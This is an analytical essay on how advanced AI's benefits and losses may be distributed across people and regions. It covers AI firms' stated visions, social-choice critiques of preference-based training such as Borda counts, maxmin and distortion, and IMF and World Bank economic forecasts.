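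In 2026, OpenAI gave more attention to how the benefits would reach people. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers ideas for sharing prosperity and "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone", which implies that the market might not do this on its own. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, in a set of principles from the same year, wants to give everyone access to AI and keep power from consolidating "in the hands of the few". The Decoder objects in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* that he presents access for users, rather than competition among providers, as the alternative to concentrated power. OpenAI could then remain a central supplier while describing itself as a force for decentralisation.

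The objection matters for the welfare profile because access and control are different goods. All ten people in the example could each have an excellent AI assistant while two of them decide what the assistants may do.

OpenAI partly answers this in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), where Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Their core belief is that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. But "people", like "humanity" in the surveys, could mean everyone or only a few. Altman and Brockman also write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Few countries can do that, so the others would have to rely on the ones that can.

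Anthropic's vision has changed less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still expects enormous benefits in "medicine, science, poverty reduction, and the quality of human life", alongside serious risks. Poor people are again among the main beneficiaries.

### Beneficiaries but not authors

Barkett thinks this role is itself a problem. The study covers only the two essays from 2024 and uses critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how a text's wording and omissions build up a picture of society and of who has authority in it. Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

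- The writer rejects the role of prophet and then makes sweeping prophecies ("self-exemption").
- Advanced AI appears as the next stage of history, when it is also the result of particular firms' decisions ("teleological naturalization").
- The writer admits real risks, but folds them back into an optimistic story ("qualified acknowledgment").
- The future on offer seems to need firms like the writer's own, although the writer barely mentions the firm ("implicit indispensability").

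Barkett argues that people in the developing world who suffer from disease, poverty and authoritarian rule are the essays' most prominent beneficiaries, but have no part in deciding which future to build or which risks to accept. *Machines of Loving Grace* provides good evidence for this. Amodei would like a group of experts in biology, economics, international relations and other fields to write a better version, but he doesn't mention inviting the people whose lives would change most. He treats refusal of AI mainly as a problem that better public understanding of science might solve. But someone in a poor country could understand the science and still refuse AI because they don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. If such people helped choose the measures of success, they might include independence.

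Barkett overstates the case in claiming that Amodei's concessions do not affect his argument. One of the study's tests is whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei's doubts about corruption and institutions do narrow his claims, since he is "hopeful, though not confident" about growth and expects only part of the health benefits to arrive quickly. Barkett also lists American-level incomes for the developing world among the essay's projections, but Amodei mentions them only for part of the developing world, in a scenario he says will not happen by default.

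Barkett's conclusion that the firms' position pushes their leaders towards this kind of story is also based on only two essays. Barkett acknowledges that no other firm is similar enough to serve as a comparison, and that the study does not measure how readers respond. A close reading of the essays can't show whether readers in Lagos or Dhaka find them inspiring, presumptuous or irrelevant.

### Five visions and their starting positions

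According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, most AI company leaders describe success at the level of curing cancer and solving energy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can; "post-AGI" describes a world that such AI has reshaped.) The survey treats those gains as a shared minimum and argues that they leave the hard questions open. For example, status stays scarce however rich everyone gets, because one person can rise only if another falls.

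The survey groups more developed visions into five overlapping clusters. Each needs something to be true about who holds power or resources at the start:

- In the abundance cluster, AI makes everyone so rich that cooperating pays better than fighting. This assumes that nobody is already strong enough to impose their will, and that people care more about what they have than about being ahead.
- In liberal pluralism, groups live by their own values and anyone can leave. This assumes that weak people can get away from very powerful ones, and that they have somewhere to go.
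- Waypoint futures, which include Forethought's viatopia, put off permanent choices until people know more. This assumes that humanity can afford to wait, and that the institutions in charge of waiting will not become permanent themselves.
- In a cosmic bargain, humanity accepts a limited part of the universe and leaves the rest to its AI successors. This assumes that humans have something to bargain with, or that the AI systems have their own reasons to offer a deal.
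- In preference extrapolation, AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This assumes that whoever sets up the process will do it fairly, including when they decide whose preferences count.

These assumptions matter most for people who start with little. The survey makes this point about the abundance cluster, which often relies on Coasean bargaining, the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people will find every deal that benefits both sides if negotiating is easy enough. According to the survey, such bargaining "produces efficient outcomes but says nothing about fair ones".

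In Outcome X, the leading pair have 400 each and the three people in the poor region have 3 each. Suppose a joint project that needs both groups would create 100 more units of income. The three are too poor to hold out for more, so they accept one unit each and the leading pair take the other 97. Both groups gain, and no one could get more of the 100 without someone else getting less. But the three end up with 4 each, when they would have had 5 without AI. A deal can therefore be a Pareto improvement on the situation in which people sign it and still leave some of them worse off than if AI had never arrived.

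The survey's other main criticism is that most visions lack a "theory of transition". They describe a stable end state but skip the period when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished and power is "up for grabs". If actors expect abundance later, they may compete for power first, and the winners could keep their advantage. Amodei addresses the transition better than most, because his whole essay is about the first five to ten years. On work, however, he moves from a period when people remain useful to a later one when the economy needs a new basis, and says little about how people who lose their jobs in between would live.

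The survey has a similar limitation to the company essays. It acknowledges that its visions come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy, and it leaves religious and non-Western thought for later work. The disagreements among these groups may still leave out objections that would be obvious to people elsewhere.

### Is it reasonable to say little about the losers?

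There is a reasonable case for being vague about who gains and who loses. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people agree more easily about disasters than about what a flourishing world would look like. Waypoint futures try to make use of this, since people with very different values can still agree to avoid catastrophe and put off irreversible choices. A vision that also specified each country's share of the benefits would probably lose supporters and might start new disputes, whereas Amodei wants a vision that can "rally people to rise above their squabbles".

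This argument works better for disagreements about values than for disagreements about who loses. A socialist and a libertarian can support the same waypoint because each hopes to persuade the other later. A garment worker and an investor in robots may support the same vague vision, but only because each assumes they will gain. If one of them is wrong, the coalition may collapse when the losses become clear. By then, the people who lose may have less power to negotiate, especially if AI has made their work less valuable. They have a strong interest in finding out early, even if that makes the coalition harder to build.

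The other defence, that detail about the far future would be false precision, is weaker for the next decade or two, when much of what the company leaders describe is supposed to happen. Nobody can say which regions will be poor in 2100, and Altman writes that the future will be "so bright that no one can do it justice" now. But he also suggests that superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei gives figures for growth and for the spread of health benefits. If rough guesses about gains are useful, rough guesses about losses should be too. Amodei argues that a concrete vision advances discussion more than "a highly hedged and abstract one".

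A vision can also disclose a possible loss without exact figures, by naming a group and the condition under which it would lose. Altman does this when he warns that scarce computing power would make AI a tool for the rich. Amodei's remark about countries that haven't industrialised includes no number or date, but it gives readers there a specific reason to ask what they will sell when factories no longer need cheap labour.

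## Whose preferences count when an AI system is trained?

A company can promise that AI will benefit "everyone" without explaining how it would settle conflicts between people, but it settles many of them, intentionally or not, when it trains a model. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. It has *social alignment* if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

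In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the model has damaged something he cares about. If he sees the polarisation and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed.

Social alignment accounts for externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and are not compensated. Korinek and Balwit include effects that work through market prices, such as lower wages when AI displaces workers. The poor region's loss in Alonso and colleagues' model is one such effect. Korinek and Balwit want the balance between benefits and harms that society would choose, not the elimination of every externality, since a valuable system may be worth some lost jobs.

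Society often disagrees about that balance, so they suggest that AI systems follow only the rankings that nearly everyone accepts, such as that saving lives is desirable. Larger groups agree on less, so social alignment also depends on the group's size. A corporation's AI can serve all its workers, shareholders and suppliers while hurting those of a competitor. In the ten-person world, a system could be socially aligned within the leading country and still make the poor region poorer.

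### From choices to scores

Developers shape much of a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a model that has learned from a large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers pool the choices of many raters to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning to move the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

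The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a bigger lead for A brings it closer to 100. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, when the raters may want different things.

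Suppose that answer A benefits 70 per cent of raters by 1 and harms the other 30 per cent by 10, while answer B has no effect on anyone. If all raters pick the answer that is better for them, A wins 70 per cent of the comparisons. The formula reproduces that share when A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. But A's mean effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. A's lead would still be 0.85 if the minority lost 0.1 or 1,000, because the comparisons don't record the size of the loss.

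Real raters are less consistent, so their choices carry some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula, choosing almost at random when the stakes are low and very consistently when they are high. With the example's numbers in that formula, the majority picks A about 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never does. A's overall share drops to 51 per cent and its lead to about 0.05. A still comes first, and raising the minority's loss from 10 to 1,000 would make no visible difference, because the minority already picks A so rarely.

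Other training steps can disadvantage the minority further. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers keep only the majority's choice in each comparison, so a 70–30 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous choice. Reinforcement learning can also magnify the lead of the preferred answer. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and A's reward is 0.85 higher, mild optimisation raises A's share to 70 per cent, and optimisation five times as strong raises it to nearly 99 per cent.

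### Pooling works like a Borda count

In a Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival ranked below it. The winner is the candidate with the best average record in head-to-head contests. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A less flexible reward model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

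Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

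A Borda count sometimes protects a minority. Suppose the majority in the example is only 60 per cent, and add an answer C that gives everyone 0.5. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against either rival. C wins 40 per cent of its comparisons against A and all of those against B, for an average of 70 per cent, so C comes first although most raters prefer A. Borda counts tend to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

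With the original 70–30 split, A averages 70 per cent and C only 65, so the minority loses again. If the pool also contains a paraphrase of B, A still averages 70 per cent, but C now beats two versions of B and rises to 77. The minority avoids a loss of 10 because a model wrote the same answer twice. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates and a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The correction makes the result less arbitrary, but it doesn't measure how much the minority stands to lose.

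Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these. They proposed a reward model that learns a distribution of scores for each answer, wide where raters disagree and narrow where they agree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, with no label showing which. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. One version of the new model did so 13 per cent of the time when it ranked answers by the low end of their distributions, and its accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. When it did not rank answers this way, its failure rate was 32 per cent, so learning the distribution helped only when the ranking used the low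 end.

The disagreement in that test came from two sets of instructions, not from two groups with conflicting interests. In the worked example, a distribution could show that A was contested, but not whether a loss was 10 or 1,000.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin, a rule that puts the worst-off first, to protect minorities. The method sorts raters into groups with similar choices and fits a separate reward model to each. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour.

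A single reward model can predict a small group's preferences poorly. One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate raters with two different tastes. When the two groups were the same size, the reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 per cent, worse than chance, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

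The finished chatbots showed a similar pattern. After pooled training at ten to one, the minority preferred the new chatbot to the original in only 45 per cent of comparisons, so by this measure the training left them worse off than no training. Max-min training raised the figure to 60 per cent, and the majority did slightly better too. These results come from 50 test prompts, judged by GPT-4, and a model that was small even at the time, so they are better evidence that the idea can work than of how well it would work today.

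Max-min training also needs a common scale for comparing groups. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 100 to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change any of its predictions, but it could change which group looks worst off. Comparisons within each group can't determine the baseline, so developers have to choose one, just as economists do when they ask whether a region has lost. *MPO* (2025), a later framework for combining models with different preferences, still treats max-min training as one of the two common approaches to diverse preferences, but finds "notable practical limitations" in both.

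### Choosing the voting rule and the voters

Maximin and the Borda count are two of many possible rules. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use it to choose a rule deliberately. In their example, 23 voters rank three options. From the same rankings, a Borda count picks C, an instant runoff picks A, and a third respectable method picks B.

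Conitzer and colleagues also ask who should vote. Developers have often recruited raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, whose workers may not resemble the people a chatbot affects. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting affected people elect representatives. They add in a footnote that small children and animals might need others to speak for them.

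Since 2025, researchers have measured more precisely what pooled training can lose. Gölz and colleagues use a quantity called *distortion*: the best average welfare that a model could achieve, divided by what a training method actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Even with unlimited raters, if each makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

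(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Here β measures how closely choices follow preferences when welfare is measured from 0 to 1. At β = 5, the limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method achieves about 40 per cent of the highest achievable average welfare.

The proof uses a small minority that benefits greatly from one answer and a large majority that slightly prefers all the others. If the groups are the right sizes, every answer wins exactly half its comparisons, so it is impossible to tell from the data which answer the minority values so highly. Pooled training can do far worse than the limit, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β when the chatbot also has to stay close to its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning reaches the limit by looking for a model whose answers do at least as well as those of any rival model in head-to-head comparisons.

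Distortion measures only the average. If the majority in the worked example gained 10 instead of 1, A's average effect would be +4. A method with perfect information would then choose A, even though 30 per cent of people would lose 10.

An obvious remedy is to collect more informative feedback. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that knowing only which answers a person prefers can be too little to identify the best model, even for that one person. Suppose one model answers better about medicines and another answers better about films. Two people can agree on both comparisons but prefer different models overall, because one cares more about health. Their data are identical, so no method can choose correctly for both from these comparisons alone. The paper calls for "cardinal" feedback, which records how much better an answer is. Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding options.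 Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of people exist and how common each type is. The time raters take to decide may also indicate how much they care.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a full welfare profile. It uses the choices of 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers to estimate each person's preferences separately, then calculates how each would fare under different training rules. Under pooled training, some people would fare worse than if one of the two answers were chosen at random. Some would do so even under the rule that maximises total welfare.

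The researchers then added a floor, so that the model maximises total welfare without letting anyone fall below a chosen level. This works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it, and setting the highest floor that a model can meet for everyone amounts to maximin. Mean welfare fell as the floor rose, and protecting a few people accounted for most of the drop. In this study, a model "harms" someone if it tends to pick answers they dislike, as estimated from 15 features of the text. That is much less serious than losing a job, but the method shows who loses and how much mean welfare would fall if they were protected.

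### People whom nobody asks

A floor protects only people whose preferences are in the data. Suppose a clothing company asks a chatbot how to replace a supplier in Bangladesh with an automated factory in the company's own country. A rater comparing two answers will probably prefer the clearer and more practical plan. The supplier's workers are unlikely to be raters. Even if some are, they may not connect the answer they are judging with their own future.

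One answer from an AI system hardly affects a whole region, but if many companies act on similar advice, the price of what the region sells could collapse. The region could become poorer even if every rater were satisfied with every conversation and every minimum standard were met. Asking more raters or fitting a better reward model would not reveal this loss, because it happens outside the conversation.

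LaCroix points to predictive policing, which already uses software to suggest where to send officers based on past arrests. The communities this software affects most are the least able to get it corrected. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment needs laws, social norms and other outside pressure, because an AI system's operator may have no reason of its own to consider such effects.

Developers can also train a model on written principles, sometimes called a constitution, instead of relying only on comparisons. One principle could be to consider people outside the conversation. That could help the clothing workers if the people writing the principles thought of them, so the question Conitzer and colleagues ask about who gets to contribute applies here too.

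### What if the minority is wrong, or lying?

Protecting a minority is less attractive if its members are mistaken. If thirty per cent of raters rejected a correct answer about vaccines because they believed a rumour, max-min training could make the chatbot less accurate for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues want low-income students to count for more, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

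Pooling can be a strength on questions of fact. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting as a way to settle such questions and argue that input from diverse people makes it less likely that everyone misses something important. But the students who need a Pell Grant aren't mistaken about needing money. A comparison records only which answer a rater picked, so the data look the same whether raters disagree because some are mistaken or because their needs differ. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to ask for reasons or decide in advance which topics have a correct answer. A modest floor is safer than maximin here, because it stops a group from falling below a set level without letting its wishes decide everything else.

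Raters, including those in the majority, might also misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as a known weakness of Borda counts. In the 60–40 version of the example, the compromise C wins if everyone is honest. If the majority pretends to like C least, C's average drops from 70 to 40 per cent, A wins with 60 per cent, and the minority loses 10.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring result for an idealised case in which raters are perfectly consistent and the training questions match those the chatbot will face. Pooled training then works as if the model picked a random rater for each question and followed that rater's choice, so nobody can gain by lying. The results differ because this model still gives each side's answer some of the time, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who searches for the single highest-scoring answer.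 The idealised case is therefore less reassuring when a developer optimises more aggressively.

A method that asks raters how much they would lose invites exaggeration, since writing 1,000 is as easy as writing 10. The lie-proof voting rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe avoid this by counting only which side each person takes, so they again ignore the size of the minority's loss. Evidence from outside the ratings is harder to fake. In the college example, the developer could check how many eligible students apply for a Pell Grant after using the chatbot, but only if it knows which users are eligible.

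## Which regions and income groups could lose while the average rises?

The clothing workers in the last section would lose their income through trade, regardless of how raters judged the chatbot's answers. Economic models can estimate some losses of this kind. Cerutti and colleagues use a model from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that sorts the world's countries into eight groups. They estimate how much higher AI would make each group's GDP after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

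| Group | Optimistic case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |
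| World | nearly 4% | 1.3% |

The model multiplies an assumed productivity gain by three factors for each group, so a weakness in one reduces the whole gain. *Exposure* is the share of workers whose jobs overlap heavily with what AI can do. *Preparedness* is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *Access* is the availability of chips, data and models, which the figures above assume is unrestricted everywhere. The United States scores 0.77 on preparedness and the low-income group 0.35, so a low-income country with the American mix of jobs would still get only 45 per cent of the American productivity gain. Its actual mix lowers the figure further. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, also predicts smaller gains for poorer countries because they have few knowledge-intensive services.

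The gap is much wider in dollars than in percentage terms. A gain of 2.7 per cent adds $54 to an annual income of $2,000, while a gain of 5.4 per cent adds $4,050 to an annual income of $75,000.

Every group in the table gains, but the model makes that very likely by assuming that productivity rises in every group. It also leaves out unemployment and foreign ownership of companies, and it does not track income groups within countries. It is therefore reasonable for comparing the sizes of gains but poor for finding absolute losses. The "Rest of the world" row, just above the world figure, is the least certain. It covers every country the researchers did not list separately, including Kenya and Ethiopia, and they gave it the exposure and preparedness of a low-income group of only eight countries.

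The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives an even more lopsided forecast. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Both groups grow faster, but developing economies' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates lasted, developing economies would take about 56 years to double their output relative to advanced economies, compared with about 25 without AI.

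### Income moves from workers to owners

Suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and the owners of capital earn 40. AI raises total income to 130, but the workers' share falls to 45 per cent. Workers now earn 58.5, slightly less than before, while average income is up 30 per cent.

A 15-point fall in labour's share would be very large, but workers can lose from a much smaller fall if the overall gain is also small. If the United States gains the 5.4 per cent that Cerutti and colleagues predict, a fall of just over 3 points would cancel the workers' gain.

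This mechanism depends on AI replacing workers more than it raises the value of their work, and on workers owning little of the capital. If the workers in the first example had owned a quarter of the capital all along, their total income would have risen from 70 to about 76.

The effect also differs between workers. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Autor and Thompson that distinguishes automating the expert part of a job from automating an easy part. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job, but wages stagnated or fell. Experienced drivers can therefore lose out while employment rises. Proofreading software took over an easy part of a skilled job, which tends to raise pay for the people who stay but reduce the number of jobs, so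 a junior editor can lose out even when average pay goes up.

Barhoumi and colleagues also report on an IMF exercise from December 2025, in which about fifty economists, AI experts and IMF staff imagined the next five years under slower and faster AI adoption, with no change in policy. The participants expected owners of capital to capture a large share of the gains, some highly skilled workers to do well, and many routine jobs to disappear. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, reach a similar result with a formal model of Asian economies, in which highly skilled workers benefit most and income shifts towards capital. These results come from expert judgment and a model, not from measurement. The exercise also assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, so it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

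### Britain's early factories

Early industrial Britain is the best-known case of wages falling behind a growing economy. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Profits grew as a share of national income. After the middle of the nineteenth century, wages began to keep pace with productivity.

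Historians dispute how long and how severe the stagnation was, largely because they disagree about the prices workers paid. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983) that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein built a new cost-of-living index for *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) and found that real wages rose by less than 15 per cent from the 1780s to the 1850s. Gregory Clark later produced a more favourable series from the wages of building workers, and Allen defended the pessimistic view against it.

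Even on the pessimistic figures, average wages did not fall over the period as a whole. The clearest absolute losses, which the national average does not show, were in particular trades such as handloom weaving, where earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

The recovery after 1850 is weaker evidence about AI than the stagnation before it. British factories still needed people to run the machines, so labour eventually became scarce. If AI and robots could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, further investment might not raise wages. If important tasks still need people, the British pattern of a long delay followed by broad gains is more plausible.

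Incomes also diverged between countries in the same period. In a January 2026 article, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) writes that there was almost no income gap between regions in 1800, before steam power and mechanised production drove them apart. British workers who waited decades for higher wages at least lived in the country where the new industry was growing.

### Young workers

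If AI is already replacing labour, the effect may appear first in hiring, because employers can stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss people. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that in the United States, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

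Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause, such as a weak economy. A similar downturn could explain part of the American and French results, but only if it affected exposed jobs more than others.

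Developing countries show some of the same signs. The World Bank cites research in China and India that links generative AI to fewer job advertisements, with the largest effects on entry-level workers. In China, the affected workers were mostly highly educated. But advertisements measure demand for new hires rather than employment, and the Bank also finds that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

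These studies suggest that the first people to lose may not be the poorest. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2 per cent of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income ones. A young graduate in Delhi or Chicago is more exposed today than a farmer in Malawi, but the farmer is also less likely to gain much directly. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used records of what people do with Anthropic's models to measure how concentrated the value of AI is across occupations. Their index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income economies and is near its maximum of 1 in developing economies, where almost all the value arises in a small professional group. They value the time AI saves worldwide at $2.7 trillion a year, but they price each hour at the wage of the person who saves it, so an hour saved by a poor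 worker adds very little.

### Countries that export cheap labour

Many countries have grown richer by selling goods and services that need a lot of labour, because their workers cost less. In Alonso and colleagues' model, better robots can take away this advantage and leave a poor region permanently poorer. This outcome depends on machines becoming cheaper than low-paid workers, even after counting energy, repairs and transport, and on the exporting country having nothing else to sell that would earn as much.

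Participants in the IMF's exercise expected robots to bring some manufacturing back to advanced economies, and to do so faster if adoption was rapid. They also expected countries without reliable energy, clear regulation and good digital infrastructure to lose capital. But they thought emerging and low-income countries would still grow faster with AI than without it. These countries could therefore lose industries while their economies grew, leaving a garment worker or a factory town worse off in absolute terms without the loss being visible in national GDP.

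Most of the actual data are on services. India and the Philippines have created many jobs in call centres and back offices, where the work is easier to automate than sewing. According to the World Bank, one large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive, and some find no effect. One freelance platform is also a poor guide to call centres, because their clients sign long contracts. The sector employs a small part of the workforce, but the World Bank notes that knowledge-intensive services provide a growing share of middle-class jobs in developing countries.

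Exporters in poorer countries could become less competitive even if AI replaces none of their workers. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, AI raises productivity more in rarely traded sectors, such as education and health care, than in traded sectors as a whole. Rich countries gain the most in these rarely traded sectors, so their currencies fall modestly in real terms against those of poorer countries. A Vietnamese factory's goods would then become slightly more expensive relative to American ones, even though nothing in the factory had changed.

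Developing economies could also lose through higher capital costs. In a model by Che and colleagues, well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. The cost of capital rises, which slows growth in developing economies before they have adopted AI themselves. The setback is temporary, but Che and colleagues warn that the resulting divergence could last a long time. During that period, a business owner in a poor country would pay more for a loan because of an investment boom elsewhere.

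Some losses would not appear in GDP. The IMF's participants expected less migration from poorer to richer countries, because rich countries would need fewer workers. A family in Nepal that might have lived on money from a son abroad would go without it, but GDP does not include such transfers.

Other exporters are already gaining. According to the World Bank, developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, supply about half of the world's exports of the products used to build AI systems. Averages for developing countries can still hide losses, since a country that makes server parts can prosper from the AI boom while a neighbouring country loses a call centre because of it.

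### Where profits and taxes go

When an AI service replaces a worker, the effect on the worker's country depends on who paid for the work. Suppose a bank in Kenya replaces clerks who cost 100 with a foreign AI service that costs 20. The clerks lose 100, but 80 of it stays in Kenya as higher profits or lower prices. If the clerks paid 20 in tax, the government could recover the 20 by taxing the 80 at 25 per cent.

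Now suppose the clerks work in Manila for an American bank. The bank keeps the 80, the AI provider gets the 20, and the Philippines loses the whole 100. World output is no lower, and the clerks could in principle receive compensation, but their own government has no new profit to tax.

This would become a large and lasting loss only if AI providers or their customers in rich countries kept most of the gains and governments elsewhere could not tax them. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said in August 2026 that the AI investment boom remained concentrated in the United States, where it was raising corporate profits and consumer demand (Financial News, 2026). Large American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

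Heavy spending does not guarantee large profits. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain leading models has fallen by more than 99 per cent. If competition continues to push prices down, more of the benefit will go to users, including those in poor countries. But the IMF's participants expected governments to lose tax revenue from wages while having to spend more on people without work, and falling prices would not restore that revenue. Advanced economies would face the same problem, but most of the companies with new profits are based there.

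### Access that someone else controls

A country that rents AI over the internet may lose access to it after a quarrel with the provider, whereas it could keep using a machine it had bought. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026) examines the ASEAN+3 economies (China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of Southeast Asia). Most of them rent the most advanced AI from a few foreign providers instead of using models and infrastructure they control.

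Cerutti and colleagues model a scenario in which a shortage of chips, data and infrastructure halves the productivity gain from AI in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. After ten years, these countries' GDP gains are about one percentage point smaller on average than without the shortage, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. The shortage reduces GDP gains more in emerging economies than in low-income countries, because emerging economies were better prepared to use AI.

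The scenario assumes the restriction lasts ten years and no good substitute appears, but policy can change much faster. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries and exempted 18 close allies. In May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. Countries in the restricted group had little influence over either decision, and a company planning a data centre there would have had to redo its plans twice in five months.

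In the IMF model, losing access to AI means a smaller gain. But it could mean an absolute loss if people had already reorganised their work around AI. For example, a hospital might use an AI service to read scans and stop training radiologists. If the service were then cut off, the hospital would be worse off than before it adopted AI, because it would no longer have the staff to read the scans.

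Building everything at home would be very expensive, and the World Bank doubts that it would work for most countries. Even a national data centre needs foreign chips. The Bank prefers to combine open models with computing centres that several countries share, which reduces the dependence without ending it. Amodei's proposal to offer AI in exchange for support would be harder to enforce against countries with this alternative.

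### Losing a say while consuming more

The mechanisms described so far reduce some people's income or slow its growth. People could also lose political power while their consumption rises. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI gradually takes over those roles, institutions could stop responding to people's interests even if nobody suddenly seizes power. Each step might look sensible, since an office that uses AI is cheaper and faster than one that does not.

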